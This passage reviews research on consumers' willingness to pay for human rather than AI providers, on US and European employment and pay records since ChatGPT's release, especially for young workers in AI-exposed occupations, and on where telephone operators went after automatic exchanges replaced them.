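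## Experiments and spending data on preference for a human provider

The future of jobs such as therapy and tutoring depends largely on whether people will pay for a human when a machine does the work equally well. Researchers usually test this by giving people the same product or advice and changing only the label, so that some think it came from a person and others from AI. The most informative experiments also make people spend their own money, because people can say in a survey that they prefer humans without having to pay for one.

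### What exclusivity adds

Imas bases his prediction partly on an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The descriptions differed on how much AI had been involved and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Imas attributes the difference to people thinking that AI's work could always be reproduced.

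The desire for exclusivity itself has stronger support. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, ran four experiments with real purchases:

- In a university laboratory, 118 people could buy a T-shirt designed for the experiment. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median bid of the others was $5, compared with $2.50 when everyone could buy.
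- In auctions with 274 people, barring some at random raised the bids of the rest, although they had fewer rivals. Barring those who wanted the shirt least had much less effect.
- Online, 446 people bid for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. When they knew that others wanted it at least as much, their average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35 as the number of people who might be barred rose from one to three. When they knew that the others wanted it less, bids did not rise.
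- In the last experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for the print if everyone could buy it, and if 40 of them could not. The median was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second.

Imas's essay describes the last result as nearly a doubling, but it is a rise of 50%. More importantly, none of these experiments involved AI, and the shirts and prints had the same human designer whether or not anyone was barred. The experiments show that people want what others can't have, and machine-made goods can also be exclusive. Imas and Madarász mention limited-edition trainers that sell for 800–1,000% more than similar shoes.

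### Whether people pay more for human-made work

In surveys, most people say they would pay more for human-made work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) found that 72.9% of respondents were willing to do so for creative work. Experiments in which people only rate the work often find a similar preference. According to Columbia Business School, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% lower than art labelled as human-made.

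Part of this gap may come from beliefs about quality. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that people who can't tell AI art from human art assume that the art they like best is human-made. A person who expects AI art to be bad will rate it lower. That prejudice could fade as AI improves, while a wish to support or feel close to an artist would be more likely to last.

The gap often shrinks or disappears when people have to pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a short story. Those who believed AI had written it rated it lower but were willing to give up just as much money and time to read the rest. Abel and Johnson's *Would you read a story written by a machine?* reports that almost 40% of participants nevertheless said they would have paid less for a story by AI. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) cites a laboratory study by Lane, Pickard and Walker whose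 title states its result, "Consumer indifference between human and AI production".

The games market in *Creative destruction* tested this preference especially directly. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games with no human help. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for at least a minute and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Across all the studies, buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Buyers paid no more for a human's game when they knew that the designer would receive their money.

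The professionals did slightly better than the amateurs but still lost to the AI. Before they saw its ideas, they had expected to beat it by 17 cents. But the human designers also used AI to write the code, so buyers were never offered a fully human-made game. The buyers also didn't know the designers personally, and knowing the provider matters most in many of the jobs on Imas's list.

For music, by contrast, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found that listeners liked AI songs better than human ones, but were less willing to pay for them or hear them again once they knew AI had made them. Most of this drop came from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, labelling the music as AI-made had no effect. Pop fans often follow a singer's life as well as the songs, which may be why they care more about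 who made the music.

Human-made images have lost ground in real markets. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies an online marketplace that began to admit AI images in December 2022 and required sellers to label them. Human artists lost out to AI despite the labels. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) finds that viewers of the Japanese art site Pixiv bookmarked fewer illustrations after AI arrived. Illustrators who drew subjects popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. This evidence counts against a general preference for human work, but it reveals little about preferences in care work, because someone who needs a picture for a website has little reason to mind who made it.

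### Medical advice and sympathy

People are more reluctant to accept AI when the service is personal. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed the same medical advice to 2,280 people in two experiments. Participants found it less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from AI, even when the label said a doctor had worked with the AI. Reluctance can also affect behaviour. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do the assessment and 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same.

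Sympathy seems to lose even more of its value when it comes from a machine. Matan Rubin and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), ran nine experiments with 6,282 people who described an emotional experience and received a reply. AI wrote the replies, but people found them more supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* describes an experiment in which people thought worse of someone who had supposedly used AI to write them a consoling email. A consoling message is partly evidence that somebody took the trouble to write it, and better software can't provide that evidence.

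People often prefer AI's work when they don't know its source. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with answers that doctors had posted on an internet forum. Health professionals who didn't know which was which preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of comparisons. The doctors were unpaid volunteers who wrote much shorter answers, so the study is a weak test of how ChatGPT compares with what a patient gets at a doctor's surgery.

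The most useful result for Imas's argument comes from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, by Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht. People tended to choose a human even though they rated the AI's replies higher, so their choice is hard to explain as a mistaken belief about quality. But choosing a human cost them nothing extra, whereas a therapist costs far more than a chatbot.

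People can also prefer a machine for a conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Of those who could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% chose the AI. They wanted a job rather than time with the interviewer, and some may have expected fairer treatment or a more convenient appointment. A pupil who wants to pass an exam, or a patient who wants a prescription, might make the same choice.

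### Trials of AI therapy and companionship

Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half could use it for four weeks, with staff monitoring the conversations for safety, while the others waited. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, both larger drops than in the waiting group. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. Because the trial compared Therabot only with waiting, it does not show whether the chatbot is as good as a therapist.

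Liana Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot with therapists in a trial with 104 women in Ukrainian war zones who had anxiety disorders. Anxiety fell by 30–35% in the chatbot group, depending on the scale, and by 45–50% among women who saw a therapist for an hour three times a week. At $50 an hour, four weeks of that therapy would cost $600, and many people would accept a smaller improvement for almost nothing. Some of the women might have improved without treatment, so we can't tell from the trial what fraction of a therapist's benefit the chatbot provided.

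Many people who use AI for therapy would otherwise have no therapist, so AI therapy could grow a great deal without taking many clients from human therapists, at least at first. It would threaten therapists' jobs more directly if insurers or health services began to offer it instead of a human therapist.

Results on companionship are mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The human conversations were short and with strangers, which makes them a poor substitute for friendship. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, or the reverse.

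### Jobs the public would not automate

Some people may object to automation on principle, whatever they would choose for themselves. Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations for their working paper *Performance or Principle*, which is summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was in 2025, and 58% if AI outperformed people at lower cost. About 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, stayed off limits on moral grounds.

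Most resistance to automation therefore seems to depend on how well machines perform, which is consistent with Susskind's argument about human judges. The exceptions closely match the jobs that are expected to remain. The 12% is a share of occupations, not workers, so childcare counts as one occupation however many people do it.

The survey also asked people what they would accept in society, not what they would buy. A parent may think it wrong to replace nursery staff with machines and still choose an automated nursery if it costs half as much. Moral objections may have more effect through politics, because a law requiring human staff in nurseries binds every parent and owner. Riley advises companies to find out where the public most values a personal touch before they automate, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*.

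### What richer households buy

Imas also points to how richer people spend their money. In 2022, the highest-earning fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-earning fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If the top fifth spent six times as much as the bottom fifth on a category, its income elasticity would be about 1.2 (ln 6 ÷ ln 4.3, treating total spending as income), which would make it a mild luxury.

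Spending in these categories is a crude measure of demand for human providers. Entertainment includes televisions and pet food, and a restaurant bill also pays for ingredients and rent. The survey covers only households' own spending, so it leaves out the teaching and care that poorer families get from the state. This makes education look more like a luxury than it is.

The finding that richer households favour labour-intensive products comes from Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*. The paper gives better evidence because it covers all consumer spending and measures how much of each product's value goes to workers. But a product can be labour-intensive just because nobody has automated it yet. Rich people employ accountants to save tax, and many would switch to software that saved more.

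Even a perfect measure of what the rich buy today might not predict what everyone will buy in a richer society. In Lichtenberg's summary, Imas expects the middle class to one day consume as the wealthy do now. That is hard to achieve for services that take a lot of one person's time, because their price rises with wages. Today a family with an income of £300,000 can hire a nanny for £30,000. Suppose all incomes rise tenfold, including nannies'. A family that used to earn £30,000 would then earn £300,000 and could buy ten times as many machine-made goods, but a nanny would also cost £300,000, which is still the family's entire income.

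The middle class could hire full-time carers only if carers earned far less than their employers, which is the low-paid future that the pessimists describe. A teacher with 20 pupils doesn't have to be low-paid, because 20 families share the cost. Public funding can spread the cost further, but no country has enough workers to give every family a full-time carer.

Trammell's point about products that nobody has invented yet is another reason for caution. Until recently there was no AI tutor that taught better than every human, so a billionaire who employs a private tutor has not turned one down.

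### The Starbucks example

Imas opens his essay with Starbucks' return to hiring baristas. This was a real commercial decision by a company with a strong interest in cutting costs, but it is only one case, and several things changed at once. Starbucks' chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. Of these, only the notes depend on a person providing them. Extra staff also shorten queues and clean tables, and customers would like that just as much if robots did it.

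Other coffee companies have succeeded with less human contact. In China, Luckin Coffee overtook Starbucks in annual sales in 2023, mostly with small shops where customers order through an app and collect their drinks. Its coffee is also much cheaper, so this case doesn't isolate the value of the barista either. A proper test would compare similar shops with and without human service that sold the same coffee at the same price and speed. Starbucks told Lichtenberg that it would expand its use of AI wherever this improved the coffee or the connection with customers.

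### Habit, novelty and price

Attitudes to AI may change as it becomes familiar, but the direction isn't clear. Christie's first auction devoted to AI art raised more than $700,000 in early 2025, beating its estimates, and a robot's portrait of Alan Turing had sold for $1.08 million a few months earlier. Buyers may have paid for novelty, which will wear off. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that understanding how the technology works makes it harder for people to accept.

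Children who grow up with AI may have different tastes from the adults in these experiments. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% had used an AI companion. About three in ten users found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, but 80% of users spent more time with their friends than with AI. Most of the teenagers had grown up without AI companions, so their answers can't show what people who have had one since early childhood will want in middle age.

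The largest gap in the evidence is how much more people would pay for a human. If a client pays £60 for a weekly session with a therapist and an AI service costs £20 a month, the human costs about £55 more per session. The client will stay with the therapist only if the human is worth at least that much extra to them. The games experiment capped prices at one dollar, and the art print experiments involved only a few dollars. In studies of therapy and sympathy, participants mostly gave ratings or chose between options at no charge. Together, these studies are evidence that people prefer humans, but they give almost no indication of whether that preference is worth £5 an hour or £50.

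In much of health care, patients don't pay the difference in price between a human and an AI. An insurer may find that most patients prefer a human therapist and still offer only the AI, because it saves money while the patients go without the care they prefer.

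## Employment and pay records since 2022

If AI had begun to replace workers on a large scale, employers' payrolls would show it. Most studies compare employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Total employment in the United States is still growing. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and the government raised its figures for August and September by 84,000 in total. Evidence of harm concerns smaller groups, mainly young people starting office careers.

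### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They use records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms have more than 26 million American employees. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure score and compare workers of different ages.

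Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as much as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

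The 19% is not a count of lost jobs, because it depends just as much on growth in the less exposed occupations. A shortfall of 19% could mean any of the following:

| Less exposed employment | Exposed employment |
|---|---|
| falls by 10% | falls by 27% |
| does not change | falls by 19% |
| grows by 10% (the actual figure) | falls by 11% |
| grows by 20% | falls by 3% |
| grows by 25% | grows by 1% |

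A young person who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one also widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. If five of the 57 had switched, leaving 52 and 48, the shortfall would be 18% although nobody had lost a job. The actual change was similar, with the 57 falling to about 51 and the 43 rising to about 47, so the total fell from 100 to 98. Young workers still did badly, since employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%. But gains in other occupations offset much of their loss in exposed ones, so the pay in those other jobs matters a great deal.

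#### Fewer hires

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people, and have not dismissed more of them. Suppose a firm has 100 young analysts, of whom 40 leave every year for promotions or other employers. If it hires 37 replacements a year instead of 40, it will have 91 analysts after three years without dismissing anybody. In the ADP data, the share of workers who leave their employer has fallen since 2022. For young workers, the drop was at least as large in jobs highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure.

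Job advertisements fit this pattern. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, American vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers, a larger drop than in related technical occupations.

Slow hiring may also have held back white-collar employment as a whole. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million figure depends on the choice of trend, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of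 a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

#### Where people hand tasks to AI

The decline is steepest in jobs where AI does tasks in place of people. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, for workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. The effect shrinks with age. In occupations where people mostly work together with the model, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster than elsewhere.

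This is the paper's best evidence that AI contributes to the gap, because a weak economy would not obviously do more harm to jobs whose tasks people hand over to Claude. The decline is also sharpest in the states that use Claude most, where young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%. The comparison between states is less convincing, since those that use a lot of AI probably also have many technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic.

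### Other explanations for the gap

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, before any adjustment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it drops from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

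The better estimate of AI's effect depends on why education matters. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic disrupted students' learning and made young graduates less attractive to employers. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment wrongly removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so problems specific to graduates cannot explain all of it.

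The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in early 2020, partly because office workers could keep working from home. Youth employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. A return to normal would not explain the remaining 17 points, which came afterwards. But the decline started before ChatGPT existed, so some of its causes may have had nothing to do with AI.

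Estimates that compare groups of workers within the same firm have proved unstable, so no single percentage deserves much weight. The August 2025 version of the paper used this method and reported a relative decline of about 11% in the most exposed occupations. With data covering a longer period and a better way of matching job titles to exposure scores, the same method gives about 5%, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group changed little, from 10% to 12%.

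Interest rates are another possible explanation. *Looking for the Ladder*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, raises them as an objection to the Canaries study. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same gap after adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work.

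Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Beginners may learn less when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues, which would make them less worth hiring. The jobs that AI can do also tend to be ones that can be done remotely. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and found that the link between AI and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP data and found that AI exposure still mattered, while remote work did not. The answer therefore depends on which data are used, and neither result settles the question.

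### What other American records show

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

The gap between the most and least exposed jobs in professional, information and financial services was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs did 7 points worse than the least exposed in the ADP data but 25 points better in the survey. These sectors make up 24% of the survey's young workers but only 16% of ADP's. Young people who could not get jobs at banks and consultancies may therefore have found office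 work at hospitals, schools and public agencies outside the ADP sample. One problem with the survey is that the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration in 2024, which affected the survey's totals.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records that match employers with their employees, instead of data from ADP's customers. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries and states during the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer workers to replace. For example, a firm that used to hire 40 people a year for a staff of 100 and now hires 35 for a staff of 88 has about the same hiring rate but five fewer openings a year.

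This study confirms that the decline extends beyond ADP's customers. But hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, which is surprisingly fast if AI was the cause. The software was unreliable, and few firms could have reorganised their work around it within months. Some employers may have paused hiring because they expected AI to improve. Tucker also finds earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic and estimates that interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment.

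#### New graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) shows what may happen to young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI. It gives each university subject an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates took before generative AI spread. Unlike a comparison of occupations, this method also follows graduates who end up in a different kind of work. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is a small-scale example of office workers moving into worse-paid jobs, though the results do not show how many of those jobs were in personal services.

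The unemployment data for graduates as a whole are less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who have left education. Unemployment in this group is always higher in June, July and August, by nearly two percentage points, because new graduates are looking for their first jobs. Fairlie and Wu therefore compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and find no spike. Graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

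Official unemployment figures count only people who have recently looked for work, so they could miss graduates who have given up looking. Fairlie and Wu add those who want a job but are not searching, which raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, and still find no significant increase in 2026.

Their result is good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates, but the survey could miss a moderate rise in unemployment. Suppose it reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 7% were unemployed. Chance alone could move the difference between two summers by about 2.2 points either way, so a real rise from 7% to 9% might not stand out. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. A gradual rise of that size could happen without a visible spike in any one summer.

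*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who do less work that AI could take over, and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. A general slowdown does fit this pattern better. Still, graduates who cannot find office jobs may take jobs that people without degrees would have had, so AI could raise unemployment in both groups.

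### France and Denmark

A French study found a similar drop in hiring, again without a clear loss of jobs. *Generative AI* (October 2026), written by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, reported that young people's permanent contracts had fallen most in occupations where AI could do or assist with most tasks. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

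These contracts represent hires, not the total number of jobs, so if 75,000 fewer people a year join and 75,000 fewer leave, employment stays the same. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. But for a young person looking for a first permanent job, a market in which fewer people leave their jobs is much worse than the employment total suggests.

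The Danish evidence is more reassuring, but older. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey about AI use at work to official registers of earnings and hours, and ruled out effects of AI larger than 2% after two years. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the research, reported that users saved about 3% of their working time. That is roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, so a large effect on pay or hours would have been surprising.

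The 2% limit applies to averages. If a tenth of workers lost 15% of their earnings and the others lost nothing, average earnings would fall by only 1.5%. The two-year window also ends in late 2024, before AI models could match professionals on half the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test.

By August 2026, Humlum was pointing to newer American evidence. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 firms by the financial software firm Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This counts against the idea that firms buy AI mainly to stop hiring beginners. But fast-growing firms can afford more software and more staff, and they may grow by taking customers from competitors, which then hire fewer people. Humlum and the two other economists NPR interviewed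 disagree about AI's effect so far, but all expect a major shift in employment.

### Why the records disagree

Most of the studies above could be right about the same labour market, because they measure different things. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer in 2022 might now work in a café. ADP's records would then show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, and perhaps one more in a less exposed occupation if the café is an ADP customer. The unemployment survey would count the graduate as employed. Total employment would be unchanged, and only a record of individual earnings would show that the graduate is worse off.

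Each type of record also has its own blind spots:

| Record | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | monthly figures by age and occupation | leaves out firms that are not customers |
| Household survey | includes people without jobs | few people in each age group and occupation |
| Government register | covers nearly all employees | slow to appear, and may not list occupations |
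| Job advertisements | early sign of employers' plans | an advertisement may not lead to a hire |

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale University measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, using the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. If the share of people working in offices fell from 60% to 57%, and the share working elsewhere rose from 40% to 43%, the measure would be 3%. The Budget Lab found that the mix had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. It saw no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole, though such a broad measure can easily miss changes in a small group.

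That finding is consistent with the decline among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in exposed occupations, so this exposed young group is at most about 6% of all workers. Even if its employment fell by 11% nationwide, that would be about 0.6% of all jobs.

Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor at France's finance ministry, says that studies cannot yet determine the total effect because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly. The decline in young people's hiring is probably real, since it now appears in payroll data, American government records and French contracts. The main doubt is how much of it AI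 caused.

### Pay, productivity and labour's share

Studies seem to disagree about whether AI has affected employment or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a large gap in young people's employment but little difference in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports that real wage growth after 2023 fell by 6.7% in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Azar and colleagues also find lower relative wages and no change in employment.

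The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. Employers also seldom cut existing staff's pay, so they may reduce hiring first. Starting salaries should therefore show any effect on pay more clearly, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear link between exposure to AI and the starting pay of young recruits. Tucker finds that young people's earnings grew only slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

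Edlich and Slok's results are hard to attribute to AI. They find the largest declines among the lowest-paid workers, including 24.3% for service workers, and no significant effect on top earners. Low-paid Americans received unusually large pay rises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and the end of those shortages could produce a similar pattern. They estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which would be a remarkably large effect for AI to have on low-paid workers so soon.

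#### Output per hour

If AI were already doing a large part of people's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to its average since the 1940s. If AI had halved the hours needed for a tenth of all work within that year, the same output would have taken 5% fewer hours, which alone would have raised productivity by more than 5%.

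Productivity may pick up later, because firms need time to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Genre and Parpais analysed a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms and found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026. These firms used it mainly in support functions and expected larger productivity gains over the next three years than they had seen so far.

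#### The share of income that goes to workers

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

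This does not mean that the familiar labour share has dropped from 60% to below 50%. The 49.6% leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, and GDI includes taxes on production, such as sales taxes and tariffs, which go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose GDI is 100, made up as follows:

| Income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50 |
| Self-employed people's earnings from work | 5 |
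| Taxes on production | 7 |
| Profits, rent, interest and depreciation | 38 |

Employees receive 50% of gross domestic income (GDI). Counting the self-employed as workers and leaving out taxes raises labour's share to 59% (55 of the remaining 93 percentage points).

The two measures can also move separately. If taxes on production rose from 7% to 8% of GDI and everyone else's income shrank in proportion, employees' share of GDI would fall from 50% to 49.5%, even though the split between workers and owners had not changed. Depreciation, the wear and ageing of equipment, has a similar effect. When firms buy more computers that last only a few years, more of GDI goes towards replacing them, which leaves a smaller share for workers and owners to spend.

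AI may not have caused the record low in employees' share of gross domestic income, since the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT. AI could also reduce the share without replacing anybody, because the companies that supply chips and computing earn large profits from the investment boom. Those profits might disappear if the boom ended, whereas income that owners gain by automating jobs would be more likely to last. If displacement were the main cause, productivity growth would probably be faster and employment weaker than the records show.

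If output per hour rose by 2.1% in a year while employees' share of output fell from 50% to 49.6%, average pay per hour would still grow by about 1.3% after inflation.

### What the records can and cannot rule out

The records rule out mass displacement in the United States up to the autumn of 2026, and are strong evidence against large job losses among experienced workers in exposed occupations. They do not rule out that AI has kept many young people from getting a first office job, or that it has held down pay in some occupations by a few per cent.

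Slow displacement is hard to see in national totals. About five million American workers leave or lose a job in a typical month, and a similar number start one. If AI eliminated 50,000 jobs a month, it would raise departures by only 1% but remove 600,000 jobs in a year. Even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, that would average about 36,000 a month since April 2023.

The effects of hiring fewer beginners may also take years to reach other workers. A firm that stops training junior accountants today still has its senior accountants, so its payroll records show no drop in experienced staff. In ten years, it will either lack people to replace them or use AI for the senior work as well, and no one can tell which from today's records.

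These studies also don't test whether customers will keep choosing people for personal services. They mostly compare exposed office jobs with less exposed work, and marriage and family therapists are in the less exposed group. If chatbots took clients from therapists, employment in that group would fall, and the studies would underestimate AI's effect on jobs.

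## Earlier automation: where displaced workers went and what they earned

Four years of employment records are too few to show where people end up after machines take over their work. For earlier waves of automation, researchers can follow the same people or towns for a decade or more and see whether displaced workers moved into personal services and earned less there.

### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

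In 1920, most American telephone calls went through an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect them. Telephone operator was the fifth most common job for women aged 16 to 20. AT&T, the telephone company, then began to install automatic exchanges, which let customers dial numbers themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times to find out what happened to the women.

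Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. If young women in Lawrence had found it harder to get work after 1924 than those in Lowell, automation would be a likely cause. Feigenbaum and Gross made the same comparison across 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched before 1940. They adjusted for population because larger cities tended to switch earlier. After a switch, the number of young operators fell by 50–80% almost immediately.

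#### Women who lost their jobs

Most women changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to find in the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace them. They compared telephone operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

Women whose city had switched were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators at the next census, a drop of about a third. Operators over 25 fared worst and were seven points less likely to have any paid work. Those who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less, on average, than the occupations of former and current operators in other cities.

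Few displaced telephone operators seem to have gone into personal services. In a government survey of 78 of them in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 worked in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in offices, seven at private switchboards and four in factories. Only four of the 33 had any other kind of job, a group that would include waitressing, nursing and hairdressing. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

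#### Women who came later

Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those in other cities, but they did different work. The table shows the change in each job's share of all young women in work, in percentage points. It covers white, American-born women, because the telephone company hired few others.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
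| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 | −1.51 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.12 |

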